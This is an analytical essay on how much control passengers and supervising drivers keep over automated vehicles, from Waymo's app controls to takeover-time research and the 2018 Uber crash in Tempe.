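In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) uses the title phrase to describe how people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear, understandably in his view, that machines are taking control away from them. His publisher illustrates this fear with the week in 2018 when a self-driving car first caused a recorded death and reports emerged of social media's influence on the 2016 American presidential election. The book has a chapter on self-driving cars and meaningful human control. Under this standard, an automated system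 should respond to relevant human reasons, and its behaviour should be traceable to a person who understands it.

The hope that automated driving increases human control and the fear that it reduces it can both be justified. A man who buys a car with automatic emergency braking may have more control over whether he hits pedestrians and less control over when his car brakes. Some of the fear arises because people may notice that they have stopped controlling something and wrongly conclude that they have lost control of it. But this distinction between control and controlling doesn't answer someone who complains that she never had a say in the system and can't change it. Wheeler's view that people are ceding control to such cars might be right about her even if it is wrong about the owner, who can still use the brake pedal.

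Di Nucci finds the same pattern in politics. Citizens delegate power to representatives to improve government and then feel powerless, and he thinks their lack of direct control may be one cause of populism. Innerarity (2022) takes up this comparison in *Controlling the desire for control*. He thinks it is reasonable to want control over both machines and politicians, but asks what kind of control would preserve the benefits people expect from each. Unlike voters, who can act together to remove a representative on a fixed date, dissatisfied taxi passengers can only stop riding individually.

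### Getting what one wants without controlling it

Critics can object that the stronger claim confuses effectiveness with control. A gardener who wants rain every evening and gets it has a healthy garden but no control over the weather. Similarly, a machine that gives people what they want more often is more effective, but they may still have no control over it.

We can tell the two apart by asking what would have happened if the person had wanted something else. Suppose a man in a care home can get to a clinic in three ways. The home's minibus takes every resident there on Tuesdays without asking, and he could also drive himself or take a driverless taxi. The figures are invented.

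| | Reaches the clinic when he wants the clinic | Ends up at the clinic when he wants the library | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibus | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| His own car | 90% | 2% | 88 points |
| Driverless taxi | 99% | 0% | 99 points |

When he wants to go to the clinic, the minibus is as effective as the taxi, but it gives him no control over his destination because it would take him there whatever he wanted. The taxi gives him more control than his own car because it more reliably takes him to whichever of the two places he chooses. The best defence of the stronger claim is therefore that a more effective machine increases a person's control if it is more effective at doing whatever she asks. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio need this qualification too, since the administrators' lights would save as much energy as the ones the staff voted for.

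The defence works less well for safety. Passengers want to arrive unharmed, but the taxi would drive just as safely whatever they wanted. If a passenger is less likely to be hurt in a taxi than in her own car, that does not in itself give her more control over her safety. She gains that control by being able to choose between the taxi and a more dangerous way to travel, because her safety then depends on her decision. Someone who could travel only by taxi would get the same protection without that control.

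A defender of the argument might answer that a person can have control without making a choice. In *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, Pettit (2009) explains the economist Amartya Sen's view that freedom, which Sen links to control, can be direct or indirect. Roughly, a person has direct freedom when her choice settles what happens, and indirect freedom when things happen as she would have chosen. Pettit adds a separate distinction between active and virtual control. Someone has virtual control, as Frankfurt's driver does, when she leaves things alone because they are going as she wishes but would step in if they weren't.

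If Waymo's cars brake gently because passengers like it, and would brake differently if passengers preferred that, passengers have some indirect control over the braking. But their influence lasts only as long as Waymo finds it worthwhile to please them, and a single passenger with unusual tastes has almost none.

### Skills that people stop using

Handing a task to a habit can preserve or even strengthen the skill, because the person still performs the task. A tennis player who no longer looks at her racket keeps in practice by hitting the ball. Handing driving to a machine may let the skill fade, because a passenger gets no practice, and once the ability to drive has faded, it no longer gives the passenger control.

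This matters most with supervised automation, because the driver must be able to take over. If his attention and skill decline while the system drives, so does his control, even though he can still reach the pedals. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, proposes that a human operator will keep feeling responsible only if he continuously perceives the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a driver cannot keep feeling responsible and also have the relaxed journey he may have bought the system for.

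The objection that people lose their driving skills has less force in a driverless taxi. A passenger who has no pedals doesn't need to remember how to drive during the ride. She needs to be able to get to places such as the dentist, and she uses that ability whenever she types in an address. People who are blind or never learned to drive have no driving skill to lose, and they may gain a great deal of control over where they can go.

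But a passenger may also lose the knowledge she needs to judge the service. The staff can always see whether their corridor is lit, whereas someone who has never driven may find it harder to tell whether a taxi is passing too close to a cyclist, and so to decide whether she or her city should keep using the service.

Some people also want to drive for its own sake. *Why We Drive* (Daramus, 2021), a review of Matthew Crawford's book of the same name, describes Crawford's view of driving as an exercise of skill and judgment, in which people balance prudence against risk and negotiate their freedom with others on the road. A better machine can't make up for losing that. A tennis player who sent a stronger player in her place would win more matches but wouldn't get to play. The stronger claim therefore holds only for people who care more about arriving than driving.

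### Choices that people cannot undo

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio require that the staff be able to reverse their decision about the lights, so they can agree that handing something over permanently is surrender. Cases are harder when people have the right to reverse a decision but can't do so in practice. The department might still have the right to vote for manual lights after builders had plastered over the switches and rewiring would cost more than its yearly budget. Similarly, a passenger can delete the taxi app, but if she has sold her car and let her licence lapse, and the local bus has stopped running, she may have to reinstall it to get to her next appointment.

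An early table of contents for Di Nucci's book included a chapter called "Delegating control, ceding control, losing control". A taxi passenger could go from delegating control to losing it without making another decision about the taxi. Other people's choices can also cause a loss of control. For example, riding a horse is legal on many roads, but few people could commute by horse because most of the stables and inns that served riders have gone.

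A city faces the same problem on a larger scale. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects. By the time they know more, changing it has become slow and expensive. The city could easily vote to remove driverless taxis while few people depended on them, but removing them would be much harder once families had given up their cars and it had built over its car parks.

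The best reply is that ordinary driving is hard to reverse too. Someone who lives in a suburb without buses can't practically stop driving, and probably nobody asked her before building it that way. If delegation becomes surrender when it is hard to undo, she has already surrendered to her own car, and a taxi service would make her less dependent on it by giving her a second way to travel. However, this reply works only while other ways to travel survive. A woman who keeps her car and takes a Waymo once a week can easily go back to driving. If she sells the car and has no bus or rival taxi company to use instead, she controls her journeys only as long as Waymo serves her address at a price she can afford.

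## What the passenger can and cannot decide

If Waymo serves her address, a passenger can change a good deal about where the car goes and what it is like inside, but almost nothing about how it drives.

### What the app lets a passenger change

Riders can change their destination on the way, pull the car over or cancel the trip, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. They can add up to four stops, but the car won't wait while they shop. They have to take their bags with them, and if they press a button in the app within 30 minutes, a different car comes to continue the trip. They can't use a drive-through, and a rule in Waymo's *Announcements* bars them from ordering a car for someone else.

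To get out early, the passenger taps "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen. The car then looks for a safe place to stop, so it may not stop at once (Waymo, *In-car features*). In the Ojai, Waymo's newest vehicle, she can also ask for this aloud through Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Gemini controls nothing else about the car's movement or route (Waymo, *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, 2026). She can choose another drop-off spot on the map, or tap "Pull ahead" if she doesn't like where the car has stopped. But the cars use spots they can navigate well, and Waymo warns riders that they may have to walk.

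The car picks the route and may change it on the way, for example to avoid a busy intersection. Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route, so a detour may make the trip longer but doesn't raise the fare. The passenger can influence the route only crudely, by adding a stop. If she wants to go along the seafront, she can add a stop there for a small fee and stay in her seat.

Under Waymo's rules, passengers may not sit in the driver's seat or touch the steering wheel, pedals, gear shifter or wipers. According to InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’*, if the car detects that someone has touched the driving controls, it stops and alerts the company, which may send an employee to finish the drive.

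| | The passenger decides | The car or the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Destination and up to four stops, including changes on the way | Which area the service covers |
| Route | Only which stops it must include | Streets, turns and detours |
| Getting out | When to end the ride, and a preferred spot | Exactly where the car stops |
| Driving | Nothing | Speed, following distance, lanes, braking, when to give way |
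| Cabin | Temperature, music, windows, legroom | What the cameras are for |

Passengers can also complain. Waymo's *Hailing your trip* invites feedback on the driving and the route, but their comments can affect only later rides, and only if the company acts on them.

The woman on her way to the dentist can redirect and stop the car. By Frankfurt's test, that is enough for her to guide the trip, but not enough for her to guide the braking.

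### Why autonomy favours both shared control and full automation

Whether this is a good bargain depends on what she wanted control for. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, start from a 2020 report by 14 experts whom the European Commission had appointed. The experts wanted automated vehicles to respect human autonomy, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa find three different things under that name:

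- self-determination in driving decisions, such as whether to overtake and how fast to go;
- freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, which includes deciding where to go and whether to travel;
- the ability to influence what society decides about transport.

On Michon's scale, self-determination in driving belongs to the operational and tactical levels, and the good life belongs to the strategic level. Santoni de Sio and Fossa first identify what is worth protecting and then ask which kind of automation would serve it, whereas most earlier discussions began with the levels of automation and asked what each one left for the human to do.

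Santoni de Sio and Fossa argue that self-determination seems to favour conditional automation, in which the person and the system share the driving, because the way people drive expresses their moral values. For example, a driver can show consideration by slowing down early for a pedestrian, or a lack of it by tailgating. An engineer who fixes how much room the car leaves a cyclist makes an ethical decision that might have been the driver's to make. Even a simple device can take such decisions away from the driver. Santoni de Sio and Fossa give the example of a speed limiter that the driver cannot override in an emergency. A car could let its users set preferences in advance, but they doubt that such indirect control would be enough.

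That conclusion is more specific than the argument supports. Conditional automation is Level 3 on SAE International's scale. While a Level 3 system is driving, its software chooses the distance to the cyclist, just as a driverless taxi's does. Unlike a taxi passenger, the person in the driver's seat can take over. The argument therefore supports having a working override, which a Level 2 car or an ordinary car with cruise control also has.

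Full automation would support people's freedom to pursue a good life better than shared control would. People who can't drive because of a disability would mostly be poor candidates for shared control too, since they would have to take over when required. Nobody can sleep or read while supervising a car, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa cite accidents with Tesla and Uber vehicles as evidence that shared control requires constant attention. Full automation would give people back their travel time and spare them the stress of driving. It might also let them live further from work.

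So the same value supports two different cars. Santoni de Sio and Fossa think this conflict is hard to resolve within SAE International's levels, and hope that designers will find new ways for people and systems to cooperate. The conflict is milder for someone with both options, who can drive herself on Sunday and take a taxi on Monday, than for a carmaker deciding whether to fit a steering wheel or a city deciding which kind of car to encourage.

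Influence over transport policy matters partly because somebody has to make those choices. Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that automated driving won't do much for disabled people if carmakers and technology companies design it for wealthy, able-bodied drivers. They borrow Collingridge's example of planners who asked citizens where a new road should run but never whether they needed one.

### What a driver gives up

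When the woman drove herself, she could speed up because she was late, hang back from a nervous cyclist, or wave an old man across the road where there was no crossing. In a driverless taxi she can't do any of these things, even if the software drives well by her own standards. Waymo says its cars follow the rules and are courteous to other road users, and that this extra care may make trips longer. A passenger can't reduce that care to save time, or increase it to be more considerate.

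The passenger also loses the ability to improvise. A driver can turn off because she has noticed a street market or, in an example from Santoni de Sio and Fossa, avoid a particular road to protect her privacy. One rider quoted in *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) said that a Waymo had taken 45 minutes to get home instead of 25. The reason is unknown, but a driver who knew the way could have returned to it.

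The most serious loss of control comes in an emergency, when a driver might break a traffic rule. If strangers surround a car at a red light, a driver can reverse or pull away through the light. According to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, a Waymo passenger can call the police or the company, change the destination, add a stop or ask the car to pull over. None of these gets the car away immediately, and she wouldn't want to pull over. In a medical emergency, though, she may be better off not driving. A passenger with chest pains can enter a hospital as her new destination, but she can't make the car exceed the speed limit. A driver with chest pains could speed, but she might lose consciousness and kill someone, so she would be safer as a passenger.

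Most people who take a driverless taxi would otherwise have been in another car, not always their own. A passenger in a taxi with a human driver doesn't steer either, but she can ask the driver to slow down or stop by a particular gate. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, compared driverless and human-driven taxis for riders in China. They interviewed 18 people who had recently used driverless taxis, mostly Baidu's, and took 22 rides themselves. The interviewees complained about over-cautious driving and fixed pick-up and drop-off points, but they felt more in charge of the cabin than they did with a human driver. One man said he was too shy to ask drivers to turn down their music, and a woman recalled that drivers objected when she opened a window to get rid of a bad smell.

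All 18 participants were between 19 and 29, and some had taken only one or two rides, so the study can't show how common these feelings are. Still, it suggests that being able to ask a driver for something is of little use to people who are too embarrassed to do it. The participants gained control over the music and the window, but they no longer had a driver who might take a shortcut for them.

### Driving as a skill and as a chore

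The losses described so far are things a driver could do and a passenger can't. Matthew Crawford, a philosopher and motorcycle mechanic, thinks people also lose something by not doing them. "To drive is to exercise one's skill at being free," he writes at the end of *Why We Drive* (2020), quoted in Mind Matters' *The Political Case Against Self-Driving Cars*.

Crawford's earlier work, as Daramus explains it, holds that some kinds of freedom require a person to master a set of constraints, as a jazz musician has to learn scales before she can improvise. Driving takes this kind of skill, because the driver uses her own judgment within the limits of the car, the road and the other people on it. A passenger can choose among thousands of addresses without needing that skill.

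Crawford also doubts that automation will stop at the parts of driving people are happy to give up. He argues that as machines take over each task, the remaining "pockets of human judgment and discretion appear as bugs", and that there is no obvious point at which to stop because nobody wants to argue against safety. He also suspects the motives of technology companies. People at the wheel have to watch the road, so nobody can easily sell them anything during an hour's commute, and he imagines cars that make passengers sit through commercials first. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has now put Google's assistant in the cabin. This is still far from compulsory commercials, because the assistant stays inactive until a passenger chooses to use it.

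One can reply to Crawford that much everyday driving is a burden people would gladly give up. Someone who crawls along the same jammed road every morning gets little practice in judgment, and she may arrive tired and angry. If she could spend that hour reading or sleeping, she would have more freedom in how she uses her day, even if she had less say over which lane the car took. People who enjoy driving could still do it on other roads at other times, as long as human driving remained legal and affordable.

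Crawford could answer that a skill people use only on Sundays will fade, and that the give-and-take he values requires other drivers. On a road full of automated cars, the Sunday driver would mostly negotiate with software. Both answers are somewhat persuasive, but they apply to people who already find driving rewarding. They don't show that a commuter who hates driving should keep doing it for the sake of her character, and they don't help people who can't drive.

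### People who cannot drive

*Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 16 Australians who were blind or had low vision rode in a van in groups of two or three. A human driver who never spoke to them stood in for the automated system. Seven of the 16 had driven legally before they lost their sight. The participants wanted information and a sense of control during the ride, as well as some of the pleasure of driving.

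But 14 of them usually relied on a partner, relative or support worker to drive them for at least some trips. Someone else already did the steering and braking on those trips, and if software did it instead, they would no longer have to wait for somebody to be free. The van ride was only a simulation, so the study shows what these people want from driverless cars, but not whether they would get it.

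In *Waymo’s driverless robotaxis are becoming a lifeline for blind riders* (Alvarez, 2026), Ruben Brunt, who is 28 and legally blind, says that riding in a Waymo gave him a feeling of "actually having the control". He meant that he could choose the music and feel as though the car were his own. Brunt travels for an hour from Solano County to San Francisco just to take these rides, so the service doesn't help him with trips that start at home. Sarah Funes, whom a brain tumour left partially blind and partially paralysed, enjoys being alone in the car. She told The Star that driverless cars also don't discriminate the way some human drivers do (*Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone*, 2026).

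Shared control wouldn't be enough for such riders. According to the National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*, many people in Waymo's early days believed that someone able to drive manually had to be in the car at all times. Under such a rule, Brunt and Funes could never have travelled alone. Stanley (2025), the advocacy director of the American Council of the Blind, wrote after her Waymo ride that Washington should let the company remove the human from its cars there. But she is a campaigner, and journalists tend to choose riders with a good story, so these accounts can't show how well the service works for most disabled people.

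In 2025, Heydarian and her colleagues at the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 American adults, of whom 1,070 had a disability or a chronic health condition. Among blind and low-vision respondents, 83% did not drive, and 47% thought it extremely important for companies to develop automated vehicles, compared with 12% of sighted people. Only 165 respondents had ridden in one, including 94 disabled people. About two-fifths of these riders had been in a "self-driving Tesla", which may well have had a human driver supervising it, so the results don't describe driverless taxis alone.

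Of the 35 blind or low-vision riders, 49% said the experience was fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. The blind and low-vision riders had trouble finding the car and knowing whether it was safe to get out. One reported ending up "nowhere near my actual destination more times than I can count". A sighted passenger who gets out at the wrong end of a car park can look around and walk to the door, but a blind passenger may not know which way to go. The same service, with the same buttons, can therefore give a blind passenger less control over where she ends up.

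Better design can close some of this gap. Waymo's *Accessibility features* lists a chime that helps riders find the car, spoken and vibrating directions to and from it, and a setting that reduces how far they walk. Companies differ, though. Double Tap's *Blind User Reports Accessibility Gaps in Zoox Robotaxi* describes the experience of Kevin Chao, a blind rider who has tried several services. He called Waymo "by far the best" for accessibility and found gaps in Amazon's Zoox.

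People who use wheelchairs have gained much less. Of the 159 people with physical disabilities in the survey, only 9 had ridden in an automated vehicle. Heydarian and colleagues think many of the others can't get into one, because current models generally lack ramps and a way for riders to secure a wheelchair on their own. Waymo does offer wheelchair-accessible vehicles in some cities, but human drivers operate them. A wheelchair user who books one gets some help with boarding but doesn't get to ride alone the way Funes does.

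Age can also keep people from driving. In Phoenix and Nashville, Waymo lets teenagers aged 13 and over ride without an adult if a parent or guardian agrees. Older adults in a 2021 study by Siegfried and others, cited by Heydarian and colleagues, said they would be more willing to use automated vehicles if they could override the system. Waymo lets passengers stop the car but not drive it, and some older passengers may have given up driving because they could no longer do it safely.

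Price limits the gains. Only 36% of the riders surveyed said they could afford an automated vehicle whenever they wanted or needed one, and 18% said they could not afford to ride again. Disabled people in general are poorer than those in the sample, so they would probably find rides even harder to afford. Among disabled respondents, 92% rated good public transport as extremely important, while 22% said the same about developing automated vehicles.

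## Supervising a car that drives itself

Unlike a Waymo passenger, a driver who uses supervised automation has the means to overrule the system whenever she likes. But to guide the car in Frankfurt's sense, she must also be ready and able to step in, and relying on the system can take away both. Because the system drives well, she pays less attention and gradually loses track of the traffic around her. When it then makes a mistake or hands back control, she takes seconds to respond effectively.

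### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone could buy a car that steers itself. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers had automated the plants' normal running and left a human operator to watch the machines and take over if something went wrong. Designers might automate because they thought people unreliable, yet they left those people every task they could not work out how to automate, including handling many emergencies.

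A supervising driver's attention fails first. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concludes that only an automatic alarm can reliably catch rare faults, and then asks who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

An operator who stops paying attention also loses track of what the plant is doing and what he should do next. That understanding takes time to build, so operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 minutes or more before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has minimal information to act on. A driver, for example, may not know that a van has been closing from behind or that his lane is about to end.

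He may also be out of practice. As Bainbridge points out, an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become inexperienced. Yet he takes over when something has gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. The automation can even mask a fault by compensating for it. If a car steers against the pull of a slowly leaking tyre, for example, the driver may notice nothing odd until the system can no longer compensate.

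Bainbridge did not test drivers, and there is more to look at on a road than on a control panel, so the half-hour limit may not apply to cars. But cars leave less time to respond to a failure than plants do, and supervised automation often relies on a person to act within seconds. Bainbridge thought that people could shut down a plant by hand if they had several minutes to work out what was happening. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could provide one, she thought that nobody should build the plant unless the consequences of failure were acceptable.

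### How far a car travels before the driver acts

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a warning, or the start of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The mean of the 520 average takeover times, each from a different experimental condition, was 2.72 seconds.

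At 108 kilometres an hour (about 67 miles an hour), a car covers 82 metres in that time.

| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance at 30 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest average in any condition | 0.69 s | 21 m |
| Level 2 automation | 2.14 s | 64 m |
| Level 3 or higher | 2.80 s | 84 m |
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 68 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 119 m |
| No device in the driver's hands | 2.54 s | 76 m |
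| Device in the driver's hands | 3.61 s | 108 m |
| Longest average in any condition | 19.79 s | 594 m |

The longest times are a poor guide to what drivers can do in an emergency. The average of almost 20 seconds came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. But when Zhang and colleagues looked only at comparisons within the same experiment, holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, during which the car would travel another 40 metres.

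These experiments probably make drivers look quicker than they would be on an ordinary trip. People took back control a full second faster the second time than the first, and a driver whose car has driven itself without a problem for a year has had no such practice. The averages also hide the slowest drivers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. A system that allows just enough time for the average driver will therefore give many others too little.

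But only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and people may react sooner when the danger is real. Liang and colleagues calculated an average reaction time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported for four manufacturers, although the manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In 1.14 seconds the car travels 34 metres, less than half the distance the experiments suggest.

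Whichever average is closer to the truth, the clock stops when the driver first does something, and by then the car has barely begun to slow. If she brakes hard enough to lose 7 metres a second of speed every second, a reasonable figure for a dry road, the total stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 30 \times 2.72 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 82 + 64 = 146 \text{ metres.}$$

She may also need time to get the car properly under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) timed these two phases separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button (from 1.95 to 5.55 seconds), then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car (from almost nothing to 21.2 seconds). The two averages add up to 7 seconds, or 210 metres at motorway speed.

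In *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory best predicted whether a driver avoided a collision after taking over, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. That fits Bainbridge's account, since a driver who takes over has to hold several new facts in mind while she works out again what is happening on the road. More surprisingly, drivers who were better at holding back impulses were more likely to crash.

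An earlier warning gives the driver more time, though Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse again if it comes much too early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm. The system can give a warning only if it detects that it is failing, so a supervising driver may get none and have to notice the mistake herself.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with an experimental system that Uber was developing to drive without human help. During testing, however, an employee sat at the wheel and had the same job as a driver using supervised automation.

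*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour when its sensors detected Herzberg about 110 metres away, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going.

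Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's self-driving system first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber's engineers had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians who do that. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the system recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres away.

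By then it was too late to stop, since hard braking from that speed takes about 29 metres. Immediate hard braking could still have brought the speed at impact below 20 miles an hour, but Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency when doing so could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. Braking in those cases was left to the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving.

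The operator was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 35 centimetres away.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this: a driver who took the experimental average of 2.72 seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped within about 84 metres, well short of Herzberg. This assumes that the driver could see her as early as the sensors did, which is doubtful at night, but a driver who saw her a second later could still have stopped in time.

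So the operator had the means to prevent the death but was not ready to use them. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board doesn't assign legal blame, and its findings don't settle who should answer for the death.

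Both automation and the operator's phone use contributed to the crash. The half-hour limit on vigilance does not explain it, because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and the phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip. But a driver who looked at her phone that much in an ordinary car would soon drift out of her lane and get a fright. Uber's system kept the car in its lane, so nothing corrected her until the system met something it couldn't handle. Uber knew that its system was unfinished and would sometimes fail, yet it removed the automatic backups and relied on a person whose attention it did little to protect.

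### Drivers who stop watching

Other drivers have also trusted a car that had been driving well, as the operator in Tempe did. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers online between February and June 2022, for 78 minutes on average. All had Autopilot, which Tesla designed for motorways, and 82% also had a test version of Full Self-Driving, which worked on city streets as well. Drivers had to supervise both systems constantly.

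| What drivers described when using Autopilot | Number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Less mental or physical effort | 73 |
| Driving with one hand | 63 |
| Using it on roads or in conditions it was not designed for | 48 |
| Greater awareness of the traffic around them | 47 |
| Taking their eyes off the road | 46 |
| Driving without hands on the wheel | 21 |
| Losing skill or comfort in ordinary driving | 19 |
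| Letting their mind wander, or nodding off | 15 |

One driver answered emails for 15 to 20 seconds at a time, long enough to cover 450 to 600 metres at 30 metres a second. Another claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up. A third worked on a laptop until the car entered a small town, where the speed limit had dropped by 25 miles an hour, and a policeman pulled him over.

The drivers watched the city system much more closely because it made more mistakes. One counted 43 takeovers in an 11-mile round trip. Another put his attention at "like 200%" with the city system and 80% of normal with Autopilot. Twenty-five drivers said the city system made driving more work, and 19 found it more stressful. Much as Bainbridge would have predicted, the worse system kept its drivers ready to intervene, while the better one gave them less to do and more reason to look away. Improvements to Full Self-Driving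 since 2022 may therefore have made its supervisors less reliable, even if they now have to intervene less often.

Drivers can also misjudge how much control they have. One driver, identified as R068, said that using the systems was "better than being a passenger because I'm still in control". He had also fitted a weight to the steering wheel so that the system would register hands on it, and he remembered nodding off after 17 or 18 hours on the road. While asleep, he had no more control over the braking than a passenger in a Waymo, but the car still needed a driver to catch its mistakes.

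The numbers show how many interviewees brought up each behaviour, not how common it is among Tesla drivers in general. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the interviewees were men. Some of them may have been careless drivers already. The man who answered emails said he used to read a whole newspaper on his phone in a Honda Civic. The researchers also didn't observe any driving or count any crashes. Still, the interviewees had little reason to invent stories about breaking the rules and falling asleep, and many said they had relaxed gradually as they gained experience with the system.

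Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reexamined 99 of these interviews to compare what the car did with what the driver wanted. They found 26 remarks in which drivers felt safe about the braking, and in seven of those the car had not braked as they wanted. Some of those drivers felt safe because they could override the car. One kept his foot almost always on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. He was ready to intervene, but a driver who has stopped watching may feel just as safe.

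### Feeling in control and reacting late

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026) reports a simulator experiment that measured how quickly drivers stepped in and how much control they felt they had. The participants were 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 from a Dutch university. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, they overtook slower traffic on a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, with a steering wheel but no pedals. In every automated run, the system steered without warning towards a motorcyclist and would have hit him if the driver had not corrected it.

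Each driver made four runs with shared steering and four with traded steering. With shared steering, the driver and the system turned the wheel together, and the driver could feel the system pushing. With traded steering, the system steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough, then stopped steering completely. It began to take over again about a second after the driver relaxed.

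George and colleagues found a small but statistically significant tendency for slower reactions to go with higher ratings of control (a slope of 0.24, p = 0.014), though they had expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control. They suggest that a late reaction calls for a bigger turn of the wheel, which may feel more like being in charge. Another possible explanation is complacency, in which people who feel in control relax and react late, but that doesn't explain why drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster with shared steering.

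The finding could also be luck. The researchers tested 15 links between ratings and behaviour. If the tests were independent and none of the links existed, there would be about a one-in-five chance of at least one result this strong. The experiment shows more clearly that fast reactions did not make people feel in control. A carmaker therefore can't find out whether its customers could avoid a motorcyclist by asking them whether they feel in control.

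The drivers also felt responsible with both kinds of steering. George and colleagues had told them beforehand that the automation might fail and that they would need to intervene, and this seems to have been enough to make them accept responsibility. But the differences between the two kinds of steering show that the drivers were not equally able to intervene with both.

### Help that keeps the driver driving

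Drivers handled the failure better with shared steering than with traded steering. They reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner, their peak force was 0.57 standard deviations lower, and their safety margin, the shortest time left before a collision, was 0.35 standard deviations longer. The safety margin is the most useful result, because some of the gap in reaction time may come from how the computer detected reactions, which differed between the two kinds of steering. The sample was small and nobody could brake, but the experiment suggests that a machine can share the steering while keeping the driver involved.

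Shared steering keeps the driver involved by giving her something to do, so she can't relax. But 73 of the Tesla drivers valued Autopilot because it gave them less to do. George and colleagues also heard complaints about having to stay vigilant and about a wheel that pushed against the driver's intentions. Carmakers can reduce that conflict by making the pushes gentle enough to overcome easily.

Warnings also help drivers respond faster, when the system detects a reason to give one. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers who received a request to take over responded 0.58 seconds sooner than those who received none. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 17 metres in that time. Compared with a visual signal alone, sound and vibration each shortened the response by about 1.41 seconds, or 42 metres at the same speed, although these comparisons each rest on five or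 fewer experiments.

Automatic emergency braking doesn't need the driver to respond. It reverses the roles of supervised automation, because the person drives and the machine steps in if she misses something. She stays in practice and knows what is happening around her, while the sensors continue to monitor the road even when nothing happens for a long time. Since she doesn't want to hit anyone, a car that brakes when she is too slow behaves more as she intends, provided that she can overrule it when it is wrong. Bainbridge also wanted this kind of automatic response for failures that happen too fast for people to handle.

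After the Tempe crash, Uber let Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking work while its own system was driving, and the NTSB found that this reduced the risk of testing. Uber also rewrote its software and, according to Fortune, told investigators that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. If the company's estimate is right, better software would have protected her more reliably than a better supervisor.

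Automatic braking can also go wrong. Suryana and colleagues found 21 remarks in which Tesla drivers felt unsafe because the car had not braked as they wanted. But one driver recalled that when the vehicle in front stopped suddenly, the car braked faster than he could have. Such a system gives a driver more control only if it corrects more of her mistakes than it makes itself.

Even supervised automation may help some drivers notice more. The 47 who said that Autopilot made them more aware of traffic said they no longer had to concentrate on staying in their lane, so they could watch for a truck drifting towards them or a car coming up fast. Fifteen said they drove less aggressively. These are the drivers' own impressions, but they make sense for someone who uses the spare attention to watch the road. However, a driver can also use that attention to read email.

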